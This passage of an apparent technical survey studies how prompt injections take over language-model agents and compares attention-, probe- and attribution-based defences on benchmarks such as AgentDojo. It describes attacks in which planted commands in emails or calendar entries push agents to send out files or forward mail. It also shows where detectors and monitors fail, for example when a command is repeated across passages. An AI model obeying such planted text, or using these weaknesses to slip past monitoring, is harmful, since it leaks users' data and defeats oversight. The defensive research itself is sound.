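Changing several heads at once is another option, but the number needed can vary with the input. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts affected its choice between two answers. Removing a single head eliminated 91% of the effect with one order of the symbols, but removing 12 heads eliminated only 66% with the reverse order. They also checked whether replacing the heads' outputs reproduced the effect, because removal alone may just disrupt the model.

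### Training models with separate roles

Some experiments restrict a signal so that it can affect routing but can't be copied as content. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses a small model that adds position information to queries and keys but never to values. Position can then influence where a head attends, but the head can't copy the position information itself.

*Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) divides the residual stream into two streams. One holds the original token embeddings and never changes, while the other collects information from context. The model also has to predict the next token at every layer, which should discourage layers from duplicating one another's work. The control model had the same two streams but predicted only at the last layer.

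Removing selected heads had effects 5 to 23 times larger in the model trained to make predictions at every layer. The figure of 23 is unreliable because it comes from an average effect of 1.15% on 50 pronoun questions, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The spread of effects across those questions is better evidence. Removing the same heads gave a standard deviation of 6.32% in the model trained with the extra predictions and 0.63% in the model trained without them.

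The control model also had two streams, so the experiment tests the extra training signal, not the streams. The streams also separate a token's identity from its context, which is different from separating control from content. Removing a whole head removes both its routing and its content, so swap experiments would still be necessary, though Kerce's training may make them easier by reducing compensation. The models had only six layers, and larger ones may compensate in other ways.

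Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, gives the model an explicit control signal instead. Each attention head has four learned directions, and a router decides how much of each direction to remove from the head's output:

```
o′ = o − Σ_k r_k (o · d_k) d_k,   with each r_k between 0 and 1
```

The router uses the average of the residual stream over the whole text to set 48 numbers per layer. Researchers can alter these numbers without changing that layer's attention patterns or values, although later layers will receive different inputs.

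In a model with 433 million parameters, setting all the routing values to zero reduced accuracy on continuing repeated sequences from 93.4% to 0%. Removing the three heads that seemed most responsible for this skill reduced it only to 92.5%. Taylor concludes that the heads are replaceable but the routing is not. However, the comparison is uneven because it sets routing to zero in all 12 layers but removes only three of 144 heads. Removing a set of control heads lowered accuracy more, to 86.6%, so the three heads may not have been the ones most responsible for the skill. Each model also comes from a single training run.

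Taylor's other tests show that switching a control signal off and swapping it can give opposite results. Switching routing off in either of the first two layers slightly improved the model's predictions, but processing code with the early layers' routing numbers from prose, or the reverse, made predictions much worse. Switching routing off in layer 9 did more damage than in any other layer, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 15.0 to 57.6. But swapping the numbers between code and prose in the late layers had little effect, because the router sets them almost identically for every text. A swap can only detect the part of a control signal that differs between the two inputs, so layer 9's routing would look unimportant in a swap test.

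## Does an injected instruction take over a model through routing or through content?

Prompt injections provide natural pairs for a swap experiment because an attack often succeeds in one run while a similar one fails in another. Suppose a user gives an agent the same request twice, each time with an email containing a planted command, and the agent obeys the command only once. One possible explanation is that the successful command drew attention away from the user's request. Another is that the model represented the command as if the user had written it. A third is that attention heads that would have read the email anyway carried the command forward as content, which later layers turned into a new task.

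A single attention head can show how these explanations differ. At the position where the model is about to write its tool call, the head reads from the user's request, which has a value of 1, and from the injected command, which has a negative value. A positive output favors the user's task, and a negative one favors the attacker's. The last column gives the failed run's output when only its attention pattern is replaced with that of the run in that row.

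| Run | Weight on request | Weight on command | Value of command | Output | Failed run with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attack | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Success through attention | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Success through role | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Success through content | 0.6 | 0.4 | −2.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The successful attacks all produce the same output, so the output alone can't show whether the injected instruction took over through routing or through content. Changing the command's role affects both, because the key and the value are both computed from the residual stream at the command's position.

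The explanations also make different predictions about other activations. If the role matters, the activations at the command's own position should resemble those for the user's text, even before the last token attends to the command. If the content matters, the attention patterns and the apparent role can be the same in both runs, and the runs may differ clearly only in later layers.

### The distraction effect

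Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) proposed the attention explanation in *Attention Tracker*. For each head, they added up the attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its response, to the original instruction. In some heads, this total was much lower when the prompt contained an injection, which they call the *distraction effect*. Their detector averages the totals over the most affected heads and flags a prompt if the average is below a threshold.

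To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, and they made an attack version of each by appending a simple command to ignore the instruction. A head qualifies if its attention to the instruction differs widely between the two sets:

```
mean(normal) − 4 × sd(normal)  >  mean(attack) + 4 × sd(attack)
```

The detector measures only control, since it ignores the value vectors. But each attack prompt is longer than its normal counterpart, and extra text can take attention away from the instruction regardless of its content. If a head gives the same score to each of 10 instruction tokens and 10 data tokens, the instruction gets half the attention. Adding ten more tokens with that score reduces the instruction's share to a third, even if they are harmless.

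Hung and colleagues also found that the types of attack with the highest success rates drew the most attention away from the original instruction. This fits the attention explanation, but it is only a correlation, and the attacks also differ in wording and perhaps in length.

### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) recorded both whether a prompt contained an injection and whether the model obeyed it. Many tests of detectors record only the first. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B, and compared five internal signals during the attacks with the same signals on 1,000 harmless prompts. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance.

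| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving to the untrusted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Untrusted text resembling a system prompt | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe for exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
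| Readout of attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The attention signal detects successful attacks much better than failed ones, while the probe for the presence of an injection does the reverse. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily both recognize and reject a blatant injection. But recognizing an injection doesn't always lead a model to reject it. They cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, in which the model explicitly mentioned the risk but didn't act defensively in 47% of the 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection.

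The attention results are the best correlational evidence for the attention explanation, but the attention could also be a consequence of the takeover. Carrying out a command requires its details, so later heads would attend to the command even if earlier layers had already determined that the model would follow it.

The successful attacks also differed from the failed ones in wording. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey had strengthened some failed attacks with text that presented the command as authoritative. The strengthened attacks made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, and the added text could itself attract attention. On Qwen they made up only 53 of 800, too few to explain most of the effect there.

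Attention patterns can also reveal an injection that the model ignores. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for each head, the share of its attention to the instruction and the data that goes to the instruction. One probe is trained on these shares to detect injections and another to predict whether the model will obey them. According to Gupta and Tembey, the detection probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for detection but only 0.707 for predicting which injections the model would obey. The probe trained to predict obedience reached 0.953. Both probes use only control signals, but their results don't show that those signals cause the outcome.

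### Attention in agents

The distraction effect is much less clear when an agent reads long outputs from its tools. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on five models with at most 9 billion parameters. With heads selected on synthetic data, its average AUROC was 0.97 on short, single prompts. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent retrieves during a task, the average was 0.57.

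In Qwen2-1.5B, almost all heads put a smaller share of their attention on the instruction when the short prompts contained an attack. On AgentDojo, the share rose in 41.7% of the heads. Attention Tracker discards heads whose share rises, so Kawasaki and Lee built a classifier that can use heads that change in either direction. It scored 0.94 on new AgentDojo examples when trained on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data. Attacks on agents therefore seem to change attention patterns, but not always in the direction that the distraction effect predicts.

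Their AgentDojo sample had only 51 prompts, and about a quarter of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B didn't change in a consistent direction when the researchers resampled the training data. The labels also record whether a prompt contained an attack, not whether the attack worked. If the models ignored many of the attacks, the low score is compatible with Gupta and Tembey's results, where the attention signal was much weaker for failed attacks.

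### Blocking attention to the command

Changing the attention pattern is a stronger test than observing it. *IterInject* (2026) reports that blocking attention to the planted text in a band of middle-to-late layers of Qwen3.5-27B reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks (32%), compared with 4 (14%) in early layers and 3 (11%) in late ones. Because these counts are small, the difference between layers is uncertain.

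Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, train a model to limit this attention. They mark each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, and they give every attention head a small table of gates:

```
a′(t,i) = gate(t,i) × exp(c(t,i)) / Σ_j gate(t,j) × exp(c(t,j))
```

Each gate lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the head and the marks of the two tokens. The gates add 46,080 trainable parameters to Llama-3.3-70B, and the rest of the model doesn't change. Training rewards responses that follow the user over responses that follow a planted instruction. On AgentDojo, the gates cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the model completed 52.4% of users' tasks under attack, up from 36.2%.

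This shows that changing the routing can stop an attack, but not that the attack worked by changing the routing. If the gate is 0.1 on the command in the opening example and 1 on the request, the output rises from −0.4 to 0.62 for the attack that worked through attention and to 0.78 for the one that worked through content. Text at one position can affect another only through attention, so reducing attention to the command also blocks its content. The blocked-attention and gate experiments therefore show that the model has to read the command for the attack to work, which would be true under all three explanations.

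The trained gates give some information about the attention explanation in particular. Most of them shift attention away from untrusted text, but in a minority of heads they shift attention toward it. Shilov and colleagues tested each group alone in GPT-OSS-20B, which had to summarize emails and flag planted commands:

| Active gates | Obeyed the command | Flagged the command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
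| Those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Those that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

Increasing attention to the untrusted text in some heads lowered obedience as much as reducing that attention in others. The model rarely obeyed in any condition, so this is weak evidence about obedience, but it doesn't fit a simple rule that more attention to a command makes the model more likely to follow it. The effect on flagging is much larger. Some heads evidently have to attend to the command for the model to recognize it as an attack, so total attention across all heads would mix attention that helps the attacker with attention that helps the user.

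### Text that sounds like the user

In a chat model's input, tags label each part of the conversation with its role, such as system, user or tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models largely ignore these tags and infer the role from how the text sounds. They trained probes to identify the role from a model's activations, placing the same web text inside different tags so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

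They then put real user messages inside tool tags. In all four models, the probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The probes read the residual stream, so they measure a mixture of control and content.

This confusion also predicts whether an attack will work. Ye and colleagues embedded one fixed command in web pages, with many framings, and ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command had the lowest probe scores for similarity to the user's text, and 70% of the time in the group with the highest scores.

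In a related experiment, Ye and colleagues took attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning and reworded them to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument. The attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the average probability that the probes assigned to "the model's own reasoning" fell from 79% to 29%.

The rewording shows that style causally affects both the text's apparent role and the attack's success, but not that the role causes the success, because new wording also changes many other activations. Testing that would require changing the model's internal representation of the role without changing the text.

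The role signal in Gupta and Tembey's comparison could also partly reflect where the untrusted text was in the prompt. The signal measures how much that text resembles a system prompt, and Ye and colleagues found that this resemblance falls steadily the later a token appears, whether or not the text has system tags.

The attention and role explanations can also both be true. Shilov and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to GPT-OSS-20B with their gates added. The probe then scored tool outputs as more like tool outputs and planted commands as less like the user's text. The gates act only on attention patterns, so routing in earlier layers must help determine the role that later layers represent.

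### Marking data from the first layer

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the model's input. An ordinary model gives a word the same embedding wherever it appears. ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that each pair of entries (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The researchers then fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

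Across six models, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on a benchmark of commands planted in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another benchmark. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for the concept "this is an instruction" responded to 39% of the tokens in planted instructions without ASIDE and 15% with it.

Zverev and colleagues also took 1,000 prompts with an instruction planted in the data and gave the planted words unrotated embeddings, like those of real instructions. The model then carried out the planted instructions almost twice as often, although the words were the same. This is clear evidence that the rotation affects whether an ASIDE model obeys an instruction. The test doesn't separate control from content, because the embedding influences the queries, keys and values in every layer.

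Marking data doesn't help much if the model loses the mark in later layers. An older method, which adds a learned vector to the embeddings of data, also let a probe distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, the probe's accuracy fell to about its level on an ordinary model, and on average the method barely reduced attacks.

The ASIDE paper evaluates single responses rather than agents. When Shilov and colleagues applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model largely lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of the AgentDojo tasks.

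### Editing the role directly

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether an internal role causes obedience. They define the role by what the user asked for, so "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" and data after "Summarize this note". The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a *role direction*. In Qwen-2.5-7B, probes could still recognize the role, with an AUROC of 0.924, when the researchers reversed its association with quotation marks between training and testing.

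Their edit reduces an activation h along a chosen direction d, but only if it exceeds the average μ for harmless prompts:

```
h ← h − λ × max(0, h·d − μ) × d
```

Editing along the role direction lowered the success rate of a set of constructed attacks from 46% to 26%. On AgentDojo tasks that involve Slack messages, the same edit left the success rate near its baseline of 34.6%. Editing along a direction calculated from successful and failed attacks in the same setting lowered it to 21.2%. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B, where editing along the role direction lowered the rate only from 32.5% to 31.6%.

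A probe can therefore detect a role in a model's representations even though changing that representation has little effect on how the model responds to an attack. This counts against a simple version of the role explanation. But the two studies may be measuring different things, since Yu and colleagues' direction reflects whether the user wanted a command carried out, while Ye and colleagues' probes measure who seems to be speaking.

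Another of their experiments doesn't show that the role determines which tool the model chooses, although it may appear to. They took pairs of requests that call for different tools, such as a weather service and a calculator, and copied only the component along the role direction from one run to the other. In layers 18 to 22, this changed the choice of tool in 82 to 98% of cases. But both requests in a pair are genuine instructions and have the same role, so the direction evidently also carries information about which tool to use.

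### What the last token carries

Some detectors look for the injected task itself. *Get my drift?* (2024) compares the last token's activations after the model has read only the user's task with its activations after the model has also read the external data, and uses a probe to detect changes that indicate an injected task. This signal is only correlational. It also mixes routing with content, because the last token's activations include everything earlier heads moved there, whatever made those heads attend to it.

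Interventions on the last token also work best in later layers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, mainly studied attacks in the user's own message. When a model obeyed one, they replaced the last token's activation with its average over runs in which the model had refused. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect an attack with at least 80% accuracy in every layer, but replacing the activation had little effect at any layer up to 18. Replacing it at layer 24 of 36 turned about 90% of the obedient responses into refusals.

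This result fits the content explanation, which predicts that the model decides late, but doesn't show that it does. A replacement in an early layer could also fail because the command is still at its own position, where later heads can copy it to the last token. Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a place where interventions work, not the place where the model first makes the decision. Replacing only the attention output or only the MLP output of that layer changed just 21.4% of the responses, so most of the signal had arrived from earlier layers. It could have got there through a shift in attention, stronger content or both.

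The result also doesn't hold for indirect injection. When the commands were inside retrieved documents, the replacement changed at most 43.3% of the responses, and a random vector of the same size did just as well. Wen and colleagues suspect that the documents covered too many topics for their average activation to be useful.

Yu and colleagues paired AgentDojo runs that had the same task and tool output format but different outcomes. In runs that had resisted an attack, they replaced the last token's activation at layer 20 with the activation from a run that had obeyed. This raised the attack success rate to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% for a random direction. The activation at this position therefore affects what the agent does, but the swap transfers every difference between the two runs, including the effects of both routing and content.

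Their edits at other positions are more informative about how the command gets there. In another set of AgentDojo runs with Qwen-2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time. These were the success rates after an edit at layer 20:

| Position of the edit | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Last token before the action | 31.3% |
| The planted command | 28.1% |
| A random token in the context | 83.3% |

An edit at the planted command can affect the agent's next action only through attention heads in later layers that read that position, so heads after layer 20 must still have been reading the command. The edit changes both the keys and the values that these heads use, so it could work by making them attend less to the command, by changing what they copy from it, or both.

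### New attacks and informed attackers

Detectors usually do worse on attacks unlike those in their training data. Kawasaki and Lee trained three kinds of detector on one benchmark and tested them on the others. A classifier that reads last-layer activations averaged an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for their own attention classifier. They suspect that activations contain more details of individual prompts, such as particular keywords, which a classifier can learn by mistake. Gupta and Tembey cite other studies in which probes relied on the length or position of the planted text, or on the dataset it came from.

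Attackers who know about a defense can often weaken it. Yu and colleagues' edits did not protect Llama-3.1-8B against attacks that adapted to them. The gates in *Heads of Security* were more resistant. The strongest attacker that saw only the model's responses succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 10% of the time with the gates and 97% without them. An attacker with full access to the model's internals could still succeed half the time, but needed about three times as much computation. Qin and colleagues report that *BASIS* also remained effective when attackers could see its scores.

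### No attribution study of injected prompts

No published study appears to have applied query-key attributions, relevance propagation or router analysis to prompts containing an injection. *AttnTrace* (2025) comes closest, but it traces an injection to passages of the context, not to the queries, keys and values that carried it. Models often represent an injected instruction as the user's own, and successful attacks tend to draw more attention. The evidence doesn't establish how much of a takeover comes from a changed attention pattern and how much from what the heads copy.

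Whether expert routing plays a role is even less clear. GPT-OSS-20B, which several of these experiments used, is a mixture-of-experts model, so a planted command could also change which experts process the last token, but none of the experiments measured this.

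## Can tracing a tool call to parts of the context reveal an injection?

Detectors that read a model's activations need access that many developers don't have, because commercial models usually return only text. A developer can still change what the agent reads and observe what it does. The common procedure is to stop the agent just before it executes a tool call, remove or rewrite part of its context, run a model again, and record whether the call disappears or becomes less likely. For a call Y and a passage X, leave-one-out gives:

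```
effect of X on Y = log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)
```

In the invoice example, the email scores high whether the agent pays the genuine invoice or sends away the company's files, so this number alone can't distinguish an injection from the normal use of data. Five systems published in 2026 try to solve this problem in different ways.

### Comparing the email with the user's request

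Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare the effect of each tool output with the effect of the user's request. They do this only for privileged actions, which can cause real harm, such as sending a message or writing a file. The system removes the request and each tool output in turn and divides each effect by the number of tokens in the agent's response. It flags a tool output under this condition:

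```
effect of the tool output > effect of the request − τ
```

With the default τ = 0, a tool output raises an alarm if it has a larger effect than the request. A higher τ makes the test stricter. Commercial models often don't report the probabilities this test needs, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them in a single batch.

After an alarm, another language model rewrites the flagged output to remove instructions but keep facts. The system also blanks out the agent's reasoning after that output, which may repeat the planted command, and the agent then chooses again. When the reasoning was not blanked out, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

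The test works well for the file transfer, which the agent would be unlikely to propose without the email but might well propose without the user's request. It is less reliable for the genuine payment. Suppose the call has ten tokens, six of which are digits of the account number. Without the email, the context no longer contains the digits, so the probability of each falls from about 1 to 0.1. This lowers the log-probability of the call by 6 × 2.3 = 13.8, or 1.38 per token. Without the request, the email still supplies the digits, and only the choice of the payment tool becomes less likely. If the probability of that choice falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the log-probability of the call falls by 2.9, or 0.29 per token. The email has the larger effect, so CausalArmor would flag the genuine payment.

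The example shows a weakness of scoring a whole call at once, which is that the arguments can affect the score more than the choice of tool does. The numbers are invented, though, and Kim and colleagues found that the user's request usually had the larger effect on harmless privileged actions in AgentDojo. A false alarm may also cause only a delay, if the rewriting doesn't change the account number.

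Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, where an attacking language model reads the conversation and plants instructions in a shop's product catalog. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent completed 71.0% of harmless tasks, down from 73.6% without the defense, and took 38% longer.

### Comparing one tool with another

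*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of tool and the choice of arguments separately. At every step, the agent also predicts one to three tools it might use next. If its next call uses a tool outside this set, ActGuard looks for a passage that could explain the change. It divides earlier tool outputs into passages of 80 to 180 characters, picks the five closest in meaning to the call, and masks them one at a time.

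A passage's score depends on two tools. One is the tool f that the agent chose, and the other is a reference tool r, the most probable of the predicted tools:

```
score(s) = log[ P(f) / P(f without s) ] − log[ P(r) / P(r without s) ]
```

ActGuard divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in the tool's name. The score is how much masking the passage reduces the chosen tool's advantage over the reference tool.

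In the invoice case, suppose the agent predicted the payment tool but then proposes to send the company's files. All the probabilities in this table are invented, and each tool name is one token long:

| Masked passage | P(send files) | P(pay) | Leave-one-out | ActGuard's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Planted instruction | 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.09 | 5.48 |
| Account number and amount | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −1.54 |
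| "Please deal with this today" | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.41 | −0.11 |

Comparing the file transfer with the payment tool gives the planted instruction a higher score than leave-one-out does, because the instruction makes the transfer more likely and the payment less likely. The request to act today makes both actions more likely, so leave-one-out gives it a positive effect on the transfer, but the comparison cancels this out.

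ActGuard sends passages that score above zero to a verifier, a language model that also receives the neighboring passages, the user's request and the proposed call. ActGuard then masks whatever the verifier identifies as an injection, and the agent chooses again.

In the run with the genuine invoice, the payment tool is in the predicted set, so ActGuard skips the scoring. Instead, it searches earlier tool outputs for text that matches the call's arguments and finds the passage with the account number. Under the verifier's instructions, which cover almost exactly this situation, an account number for a bill that the user asked to pay is not an injection.

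This search protects against attackers who change a tool call's arguments but not which tool is called. On a part of the AgentDyn benchmark with 200 attacks, the full system had an attack success rate of 3.0%. The rate was 24.5% without the search for arguments and 6.5% without the reference tool. The contrastive score therefore helps, but the plain text search contributes more.

AgentDyn has longer tasks than AgentDojo, and some of them require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results for all 560 attacks and 60 harmless tasks, before and after adding ActGuard:

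| Agent model | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 35.4% → 47.5% | 46.7% → 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 7.7% → 26.1% | 5.0% → 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4% → 0% | 67.7% → 57.5% | 70.0% → 60.0% |

Gemini completed five times as many harmless tasks with ActGuard as without it. A likely reason is that ActGuard's prompt also tells the agent to keep using tools until it has finished the task; removing injections can't explain the increase. DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, lost about a seventh of its useful work with ActGuard.

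ActGuard increased the time per task from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds and the token cost by about a quarter. Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute these figures to DeepSeek, but the success rates beside them are those of GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear which model the time and token figures describe.

### Rewriting what the tools returned

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep the tool outputs in the context but weaken their power to give orders. Before each tool call, their system:

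1. has a language model rewrite the latest tool outputs;
2. builds a second context with the same user request and the same past actions, but with rewritten outputs throughout;
3. runs the agent on this second context and compares the calls that it proposes with the original call.

AttriGuard allows the call if the agent proposes the same tool with the same arguments in the second run. If only the arguments differ, AttriGuard uses another language model to judge whether the difference matters. If the agent doesn't use the tool in the second run, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

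The second run repeats the first run's past actions because otherwise small, harmless differences would build up until the two runs no longer matched.

The rewriting has three levels, each of which includes the changes from the levels before it:

| Level | What changes | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code, tags and structured data become plain sentences | It stays |
| 2 | Commands become descriptions of what the text states, and messages addressed to the AI disappear | It stays, except inside those messages |
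| 3 | Steps that the text presents as requirements disappear | Names and links in those steps disappear too |

AttriGuard therefore separates instructions from data imperfectly. At the default level 2, many instructions remain as reported facts, while some data disappears along with the messages that contain it. Level 3 removes more of both. In an example from the level 3 prompt, an order to send Morgan a link before enabling an account becomes a statement that the text mentions enabling the account, with no reference to Morgan or the link.

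In the genuine invoice, the demand for payment becomes a statement that a certain amount is due to a certain account. Because the user has asked the agent to pay, the second run should propose the same payment. The order to send files either disappears or becomes a remark about files, and nothing in the user's request would lead the agent to act on it.

Because the rewriting loses details, AttriGuard uses it only for the check, and the agent continues with the original text. In an experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, no attacks succeeded when the agent worked directly from the rewritten outputs, but it completed only 54.3% of its tasks under attack, compared with 67.0% for the normal version. Level 1 alone let 12.2% of the attacks through.

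He, Zhu and colleagues tested four types of attack on AgentDojo. The average attack success rate fell from 16.9% to 0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to 0% with Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini completed more harmless tasks than before (67.4%, up from 57.6%), while Llama completed fewer (54.3%, down from 59.8%). Both took almost three times as long, at 32 and 41 seconds. They left out 62 attack cases in which the user had handed the decision to outside text or the attack needed no tool.

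### Four runs at every tool return

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, check the agent each time a tool returns something. Their system saves the agent's state and can then replay the next step several times without executing any calls. In some replays, a fixed probe replaces the user's request. The probe asks the model whether the tool output tries to control the agent, which words do so, and what action they call for. AgentSentry cuts those words out and compares four runs:

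| | Original tool output | Output with the suspicious words cut |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Agent's proposed call | Does the proposed call disappear? |
| Probe | Call that the suspicious words demand | Does the demanded call disappear? |

A yes in both rows triggers an alarm. The layout resembles the swaps of attention patterns and values in a single head, but here the two parts that change are the request and the tool output. The top row matters most because it keeps the user's request in place and tests whether the agent's own next step depends on the suspicious words.

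In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted to schedule a lunch. A calendar entry contained an injected instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker, and delete the sent message. The probe detected the instruction as soon as the tool returned the entry. But the agent's next two calls, which looked up a contact and created the event, didn't depend on the instruction, so AgentSentry allowed them. It raised an alarm when the agent proposed reading the unread email, a call the agent no longer proposed when the instruction was removed. AgentSentry can thus distinguish an injection that is present in the context from one that has started to change the agent's actions.

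After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned text and can still finish the task. In an experiment with 560 attacks on Qwen3-Max, no attacks succeeded whether the agent continued this way or the system just stopped it. But stopping the agent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 92.3% to 55.4%.

The defense depends on the probe. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues replaced it with a paraphrase of the user's request, 21.1% of the attacks succeeded, almost as many as when the system cut nothing (22.5%). If the model doesn't identify the suspicious words, the original and cleaned outputs are the same, so comparing them can't reveal the injection.

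### Attention as a search tool

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to trace a proposed tool call to parts of the context, without removing anything. It runs an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the context and the call, and averages the attention from the call to each earlier token over all heads and layers. It then finds the ten-token window with the highest average and extends it by 150 tokens to the left and 50 to the right. It does this three times and passes the resulting text, at most 630 tokens, to a monitor model, which applies written rules about what counts as an injection.

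Averaging attention over all heads is crude because it ignores the value vectors and mixes heads with different functions. But the average only has to be accurate enough for the selected text to include the planted command. In the invoice case, the account number would probably receive high attention too, and the monitor would have to classify it as legitimate.

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 31–32% to at most 1% with GPT-4o and from 46–48% to 1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73% to 70% with GPT-4o and from 62% to 58% with Gemini. Each check takes 8.2 seconds on one A100 processor, so Wang, Zou and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

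### Two copies of the same command

Removing one passage at a time fails when two passages carry the same command. Suppose the attacker plants the order to send files in two emails, and the agent has read both. With invented probabilities again:

| Masked passage | P(send files) | P(pay) | Leave-one-out | ActGuard's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | – | – |
| First copy | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
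| Second copy | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Both copies | 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.09 | 5.48 |

When an injected instruction appears twice in the context, removing either copy barely changes the tool call because the other copy is still there. Each copy therefore seems to have little influence when tested alone. The same problem arises inside a model when an attention head can read a name from either of two positions.

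Leave-one-out still reveals a command split across two emails. If one email names the files, the other gives the address, and the agent needs both, then removing either one stops the transfer, so leave-one-out attributes the full effect to each. An attacker would therefore hide a command better by repeating it than by splitting it.

CausalArmor removes whole tool outputs, so two copies in the same email disappear together, but it has this problem when the copies are in different outputs. Removing any one copy then has almost no effect. Removing the user's request also has almost no effect, so chance may determine which effect is larger. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over many passages, though they consider this hard to do in natural language. They suggest testing groups of passages, for instance with approximate Shapley values, but haven't built this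 into the system.

ActGuard merges nearly identical passages before scoring them, so it can mask both copies at once. Its threshold of zero also helps, since even a passage that scores 0.08 goes to the verifier. Once the verifier confirms one copy and ActGuard masks it, the agent chooses again, and the remaining copy now has a large effect on that choice.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this by repeating one command many times. Attack success didn't rise, but the agent completed fewer tasks because the repeated checks used up its allowed attempts. However, the copies were identical, which made them the easiest to merge. Paraphrases of the command might not be similar enough.

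The other three systems largely avoid the problem. AttriGuard rewrites all tool outputs together, which leaves no untouched copy but also prevents it from identifying which passage caused the call. AgentSentry cuts every suspicious passage it finds in the current tool output, although a copy elsewhere in the agent's memory may survive. Two copies would share the attention that AgentWatcher relies on, but the monitor needs to receive only one of them.

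### Results under the same conditions

The attack success rates above come from tests with different agents, attacks and benchmark versions. Even without a defense, the rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini is 22% in AgentWatcher's tests and 34% in ActGuard's. Both systems reduce it to 1% or less, but that doesn't show which one is better.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three of the systems on the same 949 attacks and 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo. The two columns on attacks are averages over three types of attack, and "needless interventions" are the harmless tasks in which the defense stepped in:

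| Agent and defense | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 26.2% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, CausalArmor | 12.2% | 55.9% | 71.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o, AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o, AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-Max, none | 33.2% | 57.7% | 85.6% | 0% |
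| Qwen3-Max, CausalArmor | 12.0% | 53.4% | 69.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-Max, AttriGuard | 7.3% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 23.7% |
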